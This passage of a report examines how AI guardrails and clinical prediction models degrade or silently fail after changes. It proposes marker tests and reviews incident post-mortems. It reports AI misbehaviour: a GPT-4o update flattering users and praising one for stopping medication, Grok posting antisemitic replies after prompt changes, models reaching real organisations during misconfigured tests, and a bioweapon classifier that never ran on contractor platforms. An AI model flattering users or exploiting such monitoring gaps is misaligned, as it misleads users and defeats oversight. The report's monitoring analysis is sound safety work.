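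Connecting software and data formats are therefore relied-on components, even when no safety document names them. The invented hospital's three safety claims do not mention the field in which a draft arrives or the word the filter returns, but a change to either could make a claim false. The connecting software also ranked first in importance.

The nuclear-style screening nevertheless relied on the weekly count of withheld drafts to reveal a failure. This works only if the connection fails completely. Suppose 5% of messages come from a new phone app in a different format, and the connecting software ignores the probe's flags on those messages. The weekly count would fall from about 107 to about 102, well within its normal variation, so the connecting software should also have its own test.

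Published advice on retesting does not always cover guardrail updates. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of tests after a change to the model, the prompt templates, the retrieval ranking or the main documents. A new version of a guardrail library is not on that list, so it would not trigger the tests. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti (2026) proposes a gate on the operator's side that stops any update from going live until it meets set standards. Chishti is mainly concerned with hosted models that change without notice, but a marker test could be one of the gate's conditions.

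The hospital can record which fields each guardrail reads, which software fills them, what form the guardrail's result takes, and which code acts on that result. A change to any of these should trigger a marker test.

### A marker test for the hospital

Suppose a new release of the connecting software lets the assistant add a separate sheet of care instructions to each draft. The text filter must keep other patients' data out of both the sheet and the main text. The hospital creates two fictitious patients in a test copy of the system. One sends a message, and the other's name and record number serve as the marker.

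The data team replaces the language model with a stand-in that always returns the same draft, so random variation cannot affect the result. Some libraries include such a stand-in. For example, NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.22.0 of NeMo Guardrails describe a fake model for testing a guardrail setup. The team then runs the draft with the marker in different places and checks both the filter's log and the nurses' queue.

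| Where the marker is (invented example) | Filter records a match? | Draft withheld? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | No | No | Ordinary drafts still get through |
| Main text only | Yes | Yes | The old path works |
| Care instructions only | No | No | The filter does not receive the instructions |
| Care instructions only, after the first repair | Yes | No | The filter finds the marker, but nothing acts on its result |
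| Care instructions only, after the second repair | Yes | Yes | The new path works |

Without the first run, a system that withheld every draft would appear to pass. The first repair sends the instructions to the filter, and the second makes the connecting software act on the result. After each repair, the team also repeats the first two runs in case the repair has broken something.

The test copy may differ from the live system in its settings or the order its parts start, so the hospital should repeat the test in the live system. It should use only the two fictitious accounts, so that a failure cannot expose a real patient's data. A script can run the test after every release, settings change and restart, and once a day to catch unannounced changes and dependencies missing from the hospital's record.

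The probe needs a different test, because no harmless phrase is certain to score above its threshold. In the test copy, the team can replace the probe's score with 1 and check that the connecting software withholds the draft. The team can then check that the patient's text still reaches the probe by sending a labelled harmful message that the probe has caught before. These tests check only the connections, so they do not replace the full labelled test set.

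## Observations of AI systems that age in use

A daily marker test shows that a guardrail is still connected, but not that it still suits the messages it receives. Evidence that a component no longer suits its inputs has to come from systems in use. Medicine has the best records, because hospitals keep both a tool's predictions and what later happened to the patients.

Hospitals usually approve a tool based on a study of past data. *Validation is not enough* explains that people then treat the result as evidence that the tool will remain reliable, although working practices, record-keeping and computer systems keep changing around it. The tool's performance may decline over time. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites work by Vela and colleagues, who found a decline in 91% of 128 model-dataset combinations from several fields, but warns that this figure does not estimate how many pathology tools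 will decline.

### Four causes of ageing

A prediction model receives inputs *x*, such as a patient's age and test results, and estimates the probability of an outcome *y*, such as kidney injury. The model can stay exactly the same while something around it changes:

| Cause | What changes | Hospital equivalent (invented example) |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The mix of cases, P(*x*) | More parents write about their children, who rarely appeared in the adapter's training data |
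| Correct answers | The outcome for the same inputs, P(*y* given *x*) | A new guideline lowers a safe dose, so last year's correct draft is now wrong |
| Upstream equipment or data | The *x* that the system records for the same case | The portal starts to cut long messages short |
| People | How staff use or check the output, and what they do because of it | Nurses approve drafts after a quick glance |

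Medical studies usually report calibration and the AUC, often called the c-statistic. A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match what happens, so that about 10% of the patients it puts at 10% risk have the outcome. Doubling every risk predicted by a well-calibrated model would leave its AUC unchanged but make it badly calibrated.

### Sepsis alerts during the pandemic

Many hospitals use software to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that the first wave of COVID-19 changed the pattern of these alerts and that one hospital temporarily switched them off. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) cites an alert rate that more than doubled, apparently in the same case. The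 increase gave staff more than twice as many alerts to deal with, but it does not prove that the software had become less accurate, because COVID-19 can itself lead to sepsis.

Cabanillas Silva and colleagues found no such surge at two German hospitals. They trained three models at each hospital, for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury, on records up to 2017 or 2018, and tested them on later records up to 2021. No model's AUC differed significantly between years. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium but not for kidney injury.

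They then checked whether the shifts would have made decisions worse, using a measure called net benefit:

TP/*N* − (FP/*N*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false alarms, *N* is the number of predictions, and *p* is the predicted risk at which staff act. If staff act at 10%, each false alarm subtracts a ninth as much as each true alarm adds. For example, a tool that raised 50 true and 180 false alarms among 1,000 patients would have a net benefit of 0.05 − 0.18/9, or 0.03. The researchers found no significant difference between years at the thresholds that mattered for care.

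A measurable shift can therefore be harmless. However, the models were run on stored records, so nobody acted on their alerts. The researchers, some of whom worked for the software company Dedalus HealthCare, were also testing their own models.

Shorter performance records are harder to interpret. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes a tool for diagnosing COVID-19 that had an AUC of about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use. The AUC ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 across the four quarters of that period. This variation could be due to ageing or chance, depending on how many patients each quarter included.

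### Risk estimates that became too high

The clearest example of slow decline is EuroSCORE, a formula that estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports its performance on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the formula predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Its estimates had risen from about 1.4 to 2.7 times the actual death rate. The AUC, which measures how well the formula separates patients who die from those who survive, varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline.

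The formula was fixed, so its average prediction must have risen because its inputs changed. Patients had become older and more likely to have had a recent heart attack. Yet fewer of them died, so patients with the same inputs now had a lower risk, probably because surgery, anaesthesia and aftercare had improved. A greater willingness among surgeons to operate may also have contributed.

If the error was the same at every level of risk, a patient whose risk the formula estimated at 10% in 2011 had an actual risk of about 4%. A surgeon who relied on the formula's estimate might have advised against a worthwhile operation.

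Machine-learning models can drift in the same way. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) compared seven types of model, from simple regressions to neural networks, on admissions to US veterans' hospitals. The models for acute kidney injury were trained on data from 2003 and tested on patients from the next nine years. Their AUC stayed at about 0.75, but they increasingly overestimated the risk as the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%.

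Davis also looked for the causes of the drift. Among the kidney models, differences in drift coincided with changes in how the inputs related to the outcome. Among models that predicted death within 30 days, some types were less sensitive than others to changes in the mix of patients. Neural networks and random forests, which combine many decision trees, generally drifted less than regressions, so Davis suggests checking regressions more often. These findings concern numerical risk models and are weak evidence about language models that write replies.

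### A scanner upgrade that tripled the recall rate

Drift over several years gives a hospital time to react, but a change in equipment may not. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (Royal College of Radiologists, 2026), which is guidance for UK hospitals, describes an AI tool for breast screening. After a routine software upgrade to the X-ray machines, the share of women the tool would call back for more tests (its recall rate) tripled.

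This case is unusually good evidence that the machine software upgrade caused the rise in the AI tool's recall rate. The data covered 55,916 screens in a Scottish regional programme from 2016 to 2019, on five machines of the same model. Four of the machines were upgraded on different dates, and the tool's recall rate on each jumped when that machine was upgraded. The tool itself stayed the same throughout. With a threshold chosen for the site, its monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% on the old machine software and between 23.8% and 38.6% on the new. The human first reader's recall rate barely changed, so a sudden change in the women attending is an unlikely explanation.

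The repair was to set a separate threshold for each version of the machine software. The tool then recalled 13.0% of women in the test data and caught 277 of the 303 cancers that screening had found. Its recall rate was still more than twice the first reader's 5.4%.

The College's account needs two corrections. The recall rate of nearly 50% that it links to the upgrade came from applying the supplier's original threshold to all three years of screens, most of which took place before the upgrade. The account also reads like an incident in live use, but researchers ran the tool on stored images, so its output did not lead to any recalls.

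*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem from a trial that ran Google's screening AI at 12 London sites without letting it affect care. The researchers had set the AI's threshold on data from 2016 but ran the trial in 2023. In the first two weeks or so, the AI's recall rates at the two services running the sites were 11.3% and 12.3%, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the human first readers. The AUC was 0.98 on both the old and new data. After the researchers adjusted the threshold, the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

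The two datasets are seven years apart, so changes in equipment, patients and working practices could all have contributed. Equipment may have mattered, because in the older data the AI recalled 10.9% of women screened on a newer model of machine and 6.3% of those screened on an older model from the same manufacturer. But different women were screened on each model, and there were no staggered upgrades that could have helped separate the causes.

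Van Calster and colleagues point out that more careful measurements may reduce a model's accuracy if its developers trained it on less careful ones. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* cites nine real examples in which changes to measurement procedures disrupted calibration.

Some models depend on the equipment more than their developers realise. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detected hip fractures in X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared fractured and healthy hips from similar patients, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner model and the urgency of the request, among other things, it fell to 0.52, little better than guessing. Much of the model's apparent skill came from the circumstances of the scan, so a new scanner or a new way of ordering scans could remove that skill.

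The College's second example is an update to the AI itself. A hospital ran the same chest scans through the old and new versions of a tool that measures lung nodules (small growths). The versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the measured sizes differed enough to change the follow-up. Because the scans were identical, the software must have caused the differences, but the comparison does not show which version was right.

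### Predictions that change what happens

A tool can also age because people act on its predictions. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 1,000 patients a 20% risk of kidney injury, and staff respond to its alerts with extra care that prevents half of the 200 expected injuries. The records then show 100 injuries, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk twofold. If the hospital retrains the model on those records, the new version may give similar patients a 10% risk, below the level that triggers an alert. Staff would then stop giving them the extra care that had prevented injuries.

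Van Calster and colleagues call this a particularly difficult problem because nobody can observe what would have happened without the tool. ACP Internist reports a simulation that used data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions and models that predicted death or kidney injury in the first five days. It found that models in use may impair their own performance and that of other models. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* makes the same argument about T-MACS, a tool for assessing possible heart attacks. The mechanism is convincing, but a simulation cannot establish how much it degrades real tools.

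As a precaution, auditors can collect evidence before anyone acts on the AI's output. The College describes an audit of a tool for finding pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, that starts in "shadow mode", with the AI's results hidden from clinicians. Auditors compare its results with radiologists' reports and examine the disagreements, then repeat the audit once clinicians can see the results. The shadow phase provides a baseline that the tool has not influenced, although this baseline also goes out of date. After the shadow phase, the hospital should record what staff did after each alert, so that an alert that prevented an injury is not mistaken for a false alarm.

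### Whether reviewers become less careful

The evidence that people check an AI tool less carefully over time is much more limited. The College illustrates the danger with a hypothetical case. A radiographer notices an abnormality on a child's brain scan but does not report it, assuming that the AI will mark the scan as urgent. The AI was not designed for children, and the diagnosis comes several hours late.

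*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* suggests monitoring how often users override a tool and how long they take to respond. Both signals are easy to collect but ambiguous. If nurses at the invented hospital used to edit 60% of drafts and now edit 40%, the drafts may have improved or the nurses may have stopped reading them closely. Faster approval could likewise mean more experience or less attention.

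A trial with planted errors can distinguish between these explanations. In the original trial for the safety case, nurses corrected 292 of 300 planted conflicts with patients' records. If they corrected only 270 of 300 a year later, they would be missing 10%. At that rate, if 2% of drafts contained a conflict, the most permitted, two in every 1,000 sent replies would contain one, double the hospital's limit. The trial has to resemble ordinary work because nurses who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual.

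### Text filters and old test sets

Published measurements of text guardrails over months of real use are also scarce, probably because the companies that host and supply AI hold most of the information about how people use it and have business and privacy reasons not to share it. Stein and Dunlop (2024) describe this problem in *Safe beyond sale*, a post for the Ada Lovelace Institute. Incident reporting was voluntary when they wrote.

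The nearest evidence comes from an experiment in which Tsatsos's probe thresholds, set on one public collection of prompts, missed most of the toxic prompts in another. Changes in language or misuse over time could have a similar effect, but the result does not show how fast probes age, because the two collections differ in purpose as well as wording.

A test set can go out of date without visible signs. Suppose that two years after approval, 30% of the harmful messages sent to the invented hospital use new slang, and the probe catches 30% of those and still catches 70% of the rest. Its true catch rate has fallen from 70% to 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but the measured rate on the old test set is still 70% because that set contains no new slang.

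Fresh examples of harmful messages are difficult to find. If the data team takes them only from messages the probe flagged, the new test set will contain only messages the probe can catch. At the original 70% catch rate, someone would have to read about 3,300 unflagged messages to find one harmful message the probe missed.

A targeted test takes less work. If a nurse notices the new slang, the team can write 50 harmful messages that use it. The system would flag about 35 of them at the old catch rate and about 15 at the new one, a difference too large to be chance. However, this test depends on somebody noticing the slang first.

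Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, advises organisations to test new model versions on a fixed test set and to update the set when needed. The hospital should keep the old set when it adds a new one. If it replaced the old set, it could not compare this year's result with last year's, because either the probe or the questions could explain a change.

### How many hospitals re-check their tools

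Survey figures suggest that many hospitals do not check AI tools locally. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI tools after introducing them in 2024. Most of those hospitals had no way to detect drift continuously. The paper also reports that 47.4% did not evaluate accuracy after deployment, which it wrongly calls a majority.

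The two figures can both be right. If 58.1% of hospitals monitored their tools, 41.9% did not. Assuming that both figures describe the same hospitals, at least another 5.5% must have monitored only things other than accuracy, such as usage or speed. A hospital that reports monitoring its AI may therefore not know whether the AI is still accurate. Comparable figures for other industries are hard to find, and Stein and Dunlop describe a general lack of information about where organisations use AI.

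Record-keeping rules help only with the components they cover. Since October 2024, UK providers have had to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation, such as X-rays. It lists each product's supplier, name, current version and installation dates. An entry for the Scottish screening tool would have shown no change when its recall rate tripled, because the upgrade was to the X-ray machine. Hospitals therefore also need to record the versions of the equipment that supplies images to each tool.

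### Reviews by calendar and reviews by measurement

Reviewing on a fixed schedule works well for slow drift. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* reports that QRISK, a British calculator for the risk of heart disease and stroke, is updated every year with recent data. A yearly review would probably have been frequent enough for EuroSCORE too. Its overestimation grew by about 7% a year on average, so a hospital willing to tolerate a further 20% would have had more than two years to act.

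The same yearly review would have been far too slow to catch the effect of the scanner upgrade, which tripled the recall rate at once. The problem would have lasted about six months on average before the next review. A monthly count would have shown it straight away, because even the lowest rate after the upgrade was well above the highest rate before it.

Measurements are useful as triggers only if they arrive soon enough. Kelly and colleagues could adjust their threshold after about two weeks because they knew the recall rate immediately. Learning which cancers the AI had missed takes much longer. British women in this age group are screened every three years, and the researchers' study of older records followed each woman for 39 months to include cancers that appeared later. By the time a hospital had such results, they would describe how accurate its AI had been more than three years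 before.

Even the cancers that screening finds are too few for a weekly check. The London trial found 73 cancers in 9,266 screens over about six weeks, or roughly 12 a week, so one missed cancer would change the weekly catch rate by eight percentage points. The recall rate is steadier but mostly reflects false alarms. If it falls, the AI may be raising fewer false alarms or missing more cancers.

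The College suggests watching for drift between full audits through indirect signs, such as turnaround time or how often the AI flags an abnormality. The full audits measure how often the AI and radiologists disagree. In the College's example, a rise in disagreement from 3% to 8% over two audits leads to closer monitoring and a review of the cases. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of cases audited. If the true rate were still 3%, chance alone would produce a rate of 8% or more in about one in 16 audits of 50 cases, but in fewer than one in 1,000 audits of 200 cases. The College adds that auditors looking only for a change over time may not need to settle who was right in every case, as long as they always use the same method.

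Scheduled reviews are still necessary for problems that routine measurements miss. Helsedirektoratet recommends periodic validation to find errors that are hard to notice in everyday use. It also calls for regular security tests even if the system has not changed, since someone may have discovered a new vulnerability or altered the system without permission. For the invented hospital, the yearly test of the probe and the trial with planted errors should run on a fixed schedule, while counts of flags and edits can trigger extra reviews.

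### Tracing a decline to its cause

A trigger shows that something has changed, but not which component. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate thresholds for issuing a warning and for stopping the tool, and treats retraining as an option only after someone has investigated the cause. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, also recommends looking for the cause first. If the developers then change the model, it recommends repeating every test done before the original release. This is stricter than the EU's general product guidance, which doesn't require repeating tests of unaffected parts. Repeating every test would be slow for a hospital that often adjusts a threshold.

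Suppose the invented hospital's weekly flags jump from about 107 to 160. The IT team could narrow down the cause in three steps:

1. Run the fixed test set directly through the assistant. If the scores differ from last time, something inside the system has changed, perhaps because of an unannounced update.
2. If the scores are the same, send messages from a fictitious patient through the portal and compare what reaches the model with a stored copy from last year. A difference points to the portal or the data feed.
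3. If nothing differs there either, have a nurse label a sample of the newly flagged messages. If most are harmful, misuse has increased and the probe is working. If most are harmless, patients are probably writing about new subjects or in new ways, and the probe or its threshold needs review.

The second step is necessary because stored test messages bypass the portal. Their scores would stay the same even if the portal began cutting every live message in half.

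## Incidents after changes that review did not catch

Companies that run large AI services have far more staff and tools than a hospital for tracing a decline to its cause, but can still take weeks to find it. Several have published post-mortems, which explain what failed and why, after harmful changes passed their reviews. The faults were in different components, including a model, a prompt, a data file and the settings of a guardrail.

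### A ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT with a newly trained version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains a model by scoring its answers with several reward signals and adjusting it to produce higher-scoring ones. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed the handling of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

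The combined model then went through automated tests of its abilities and behaviour, safety tests aimed mainly at malicious users, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, and a trial with a small number of users. The automated tests generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the model. Some staff said its behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, and released the update.

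The new ChatGPT model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* repeats an example from CNN, in which a user wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and ChatGPT replied, "I am so proud of you." OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

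OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days and concluded on Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days of bad advice could reach very many people.

Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over behavioural issues, such as deception or personality, even if the only evidence was its testers' judgement. The second change probably matters more, because a sycophancy test would not catch the next unexpected change in behaviour.

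### Changes to Grok's prompt

xAI's chatbot Grok replies to posts on the social network X. On May 14, 2025, someone changed its system prompt without authorisation, and its replies began to include claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI admitted that the change had bypassed its review process for prompts, in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The Decoder points out that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February. This time xAI promised to publish its prompts, review changes more strictly and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

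Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic messages and Nazi references. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed a July 7 update to code upstream of the bot, saying it had added outdated instructions to the prompt. The replies were public, so the problem was obvious, and xAI paused them the next day. It then removed the old code, published the new system prompt and said it had added pre-release checks.

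*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) points to a different change, an edit xAI made to Grok's published instructions over the July 4 weekend. The edit told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Both changes could have contributed, but outsiders cannot separate their effects because only xAI can rerun the bot without each one. Czopek could find the weekend edit because xAI had published the prompt, but if xAI's account is right, the model also received text that was not published.

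### Two rounds of degraded answers at Anthropic

In August 2025, users complained that the answers from Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. The models had not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three faults in the software and servers that run them:

- From August 5, some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of its requests at first. On August 29, a routine change to the way Anthropic shares out requests between servers increased the figure, which reached 16% in the worst hour.
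- A wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.
- Engineers rewrote the code that picks each next word and removed a workaround from December 2024, because they believed they had fixed the fault behind it. The workaround had also been hiding a separate fault in a fast, approximate search for the likeliest words, which sometimes returned completely wrong results.

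Anthropic normally checks such changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and an initial release to a small group. These checks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. A fault that affects a small share of requests is also hard to detect from a test score. Suppose 200 of 1,000 test answers are normally wrong, with a random variation of about 13, and misrouting makes half of the otherwise correct answers it affects wrong. Misrouting 0.8% of requests would add about three errors, too few to distinguish from chance, while misrouting 16% would add about 64.

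Users noticed the decline first, but their early reports looked like ordinary complaints. Anthropic began an investigation in late August and deployed the routing fix on September 4. Its privacy rules slowed the search because they limit when engineers can read users' conversations. The company promised more sensitive evaluations and decided to run them continuously on the live service, because a test on a separate copy would not show live requests going to the wrong servers.

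In spring 2026, users were again the first to notice a decline, in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three more changes. On March 4, Anthropic reduced the tool's default amount of reasoning to make it faster. Anthropic's tests had shown a slight loss of quality, so the mistake was misjudging what users wanted. The company reversed the change on April 7.

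The other two changes had unexpected effects. From March 26, the tool was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it keep deleting earlier reasoning at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. On April 16, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more, and code quality fell.

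The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and the staff's own use of the tool. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. The prompt line passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the damage only when it used a broader set of tests and removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One of those tests showed a 3% drop.

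These failures affected quality rather than safety, but a similar edit could be dangerous elsewhere. For example, if the hypothetical hospital limited its drafts to 100 words, the model might leave out a warning about a drug.

Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. It also plans to release risky changes gradually and have more staff use the public version of the tool. The evaluations it promised in 2025 were meant for the service that runs the models. The 2026 faults were in the tool built on top of that service, which was itself unaffected, and Anthropic's evaluations again failed to reproduce the problem at first.

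### A data file that stopped Cloudflare's network

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a bot. The model relies on a "feature file" that lists the traits it should consider. A database query rebuilds the file every five minutes, and Cloudflare distributes it across its whole network so that the model can keep up with new kinds of bot.

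On November 18, 2025, engineers changed the permissions on that database. The change gave the query access to a second set of tables, and it began to return duplicate entries (Cloudflare, 2025). The resulting file exceeded the software's limit of 200 features. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but also that about 60 features were normally in use. The list must therefore have more than tripled, unless it already contained entries that the model did not use.

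Cloudflare was introducing the permission change gradually, a common precaution. But each new feature file went quickly to every machine, and the software did not check Cloudflare's own files as strictly as files from users. The oversized file crashed the newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software, and visitors saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked many real visitors.

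An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first customer errors. Finding the cause took much longer, and the gradual release of the new database permissions made it harder. While only part of the database had them, each rebuild could produce a good file or a bad one, so the network kept recovering and failing again. The engineers first suspected an attack. They later restored an earlier file, and most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30.

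Cloudflare then began changing its software to check internally generated files as carefully as users' files. It also planned to add more switches for turning off a feature everywhere at once, and to review how each part of its traffic software responds to errors.

### A guardrail that did not run for eleven months

Anthropic uses classifiers to block requests for help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports the company's disclosure, in its August 2026 Risk Report, that the classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where outside contractors chat with models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges.

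A setting meant only for internal use caused the incident. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so there were no records of flagged messages to review. The guardrail had apparently never worked on this path, as in several of the software faults that Liao studied. The harmful change was releasing the new models with the setting in place.

Anthropic did not consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk in its previous Risk Report, published in February 2026 while the gap was still open. It relied on outside vendors to vet the contractors, and many of those vendors had no screening that could stop someone with dangerous intentions.

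After finding the gap, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything people had written on the platforms during those months. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the exercise transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

This is reassuring, but staff could review only what Sonnet 5 had flagged. Anthropic raised its rating of the February risk from very low to low and wrote that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

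The components people rely on also include the isolation of test environments. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) reports that three organisations were reached.

### Whether the review methods would have helped

The table indicates whether the nuclear-style scoping tests, tracing through a written safety argument, or a marker test would have put the changed component under review. Answers marked "Guess" rely heavily on hindsight.

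| Changed component | How long the fault lasted | First sign | Scoping tests | Argument tracing | Marker test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model (OpenAI, 2025) | About five days | Usage and user feedback | Yes, but OpenAI already reviewed it | Probably: a written rule had no release test | No |
| Code that adds to the prompt (xAI, July 2025) | Less than a day | Public replies | Yes | Guess | Yes, if xAI's explanation is right |
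| Serving software (Anthropic, 2025) | About a month | User complaints | Yes | Guess | For the misrouting only |
| Session history and prompt (Anthropic, 2026) | 15 days for the history, four for the prompt | User complaints | Yes | Guess | For the history only, and perhaps not there |
| Database permissions behind a data file (Cloudflare, 2025) | About three hours | Automated test | Guess | Guess | Only after the damage had begun |
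| Guardrail setting (Anthropic, 2025–26) | Eleven months | No alarm | Yes | No: the assessment left out the platforms | Yes, but a guess that anyone would have tried that path |

The scoping tests do well partly because the support-failure test can cover almost anything that supplies a model with text or carries its answers. That breadth would not have helped OpenAI, which had reviewed the right component but had not checked the properties that mattered. At Cloudflare, a reviewer would have had to trace from the bot scores to the feature file, then to the query, then to the database permissions. A reviewer who applied the NRC's limit on hypothetical failures might have stopped before the permissions.

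The GPT-4o update is the strongest example in favour of argument tracing. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, but no release test measured it. A safety case that listed those rules as claims would have revealed the missing test before anyone knew how the new model behaved. This assumes that OpenAI would have counted sycophancy as a safety matter, though we can only guess. At Cloudflare, the query depended on an old assumption that it would return columns from only one database. Tracing would have found the problem only if somebody had written that assumption down.

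The case for a marker test is strongest for Anthropic's missing guardrail. Anthropic could have used a contractor's account to send a message that the classifier was known to block, and seen that the system neither blocked nor logged it. But the company had left the feedback platforms out of its assessment, so it might not have thought to use such an account. Testing every route to the model would solve this only if the list of routes was complete.

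Engineers could have tested for the misrouting by sending tagged requests and recording which type of server answered. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, about 370 requests from separate sessions would give a 95% chance of catching at least one error. This is much more practical than looking for the fault in the quality of the answers, because a single request on the wrong server proves that the routing has failed.

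A tester could have tested Claude Code's history by resuming an idle session with a stand-in model, putting a made-up name in its new reasoning, and checking whether the name was still there after the next few turns. The change concerned idle sessions, so a tester had a good reason to try this without knowing about the bug. Even so, the test might have passed, because one of the unrelated experiments suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions.

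xAI could have compared the full text reaching the model with the approved prompt after every code release. This would have revealed any instructions that the upstream code added, but it would not have questioned the weekend edit, which was part of the published prompt.

### What published incidents leave out

Companies choose which incidents to publish and how much to say about them. The Next Web reports that Anthropic redacted one incident entirely from its August report. Anthropic had one of its own models write a review, which ranked that incident among the most informative about model alignment. In a letter published on September 2, 2026, US Rep. Casar complained that Anthropic had not released the logs he wanted on the July disclosures and had not fully answered most of his questions (Rep. Casar's office, 2026).

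Fuller disclosure can also make a company look worse than its competitors. Three of the six rows in the table concern Anthropic, which may reflect its willingness to publish as much as the number of its mistakes. The commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) credits the company with revealing alarming information it did not have to disclose, but only on the assumption that it is not leaving out the worst.

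Published incidents probably also include too few guardrail failures. People affected by flattery, forgetfulness or error pages can complain, but someone who gets past a disconnected guardrail may welcome the failure and not report it. The guardrail fault in the table lasted far longer than any of the others, and similar faults may still be undiscovered.

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases, because changes that caused no harm rarely get a post-mortem. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, too few to estimate how often such an update goes wrong. The Future Society counted 143 updates from public changelogs, where a company is unlikely to list a change to database permissions or to how it distributes requests between servers.

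The same gap makes it hard to judge the review methods. A rule that sent every change to full review would have covered all six rows of the table, but it would also have stopped much of the companies' ordinary work. A fairer trial would apply each method to every change a company made in a year, with the results of those changes hidden, and then count how many harmful and how many harmless changes the method flagged.
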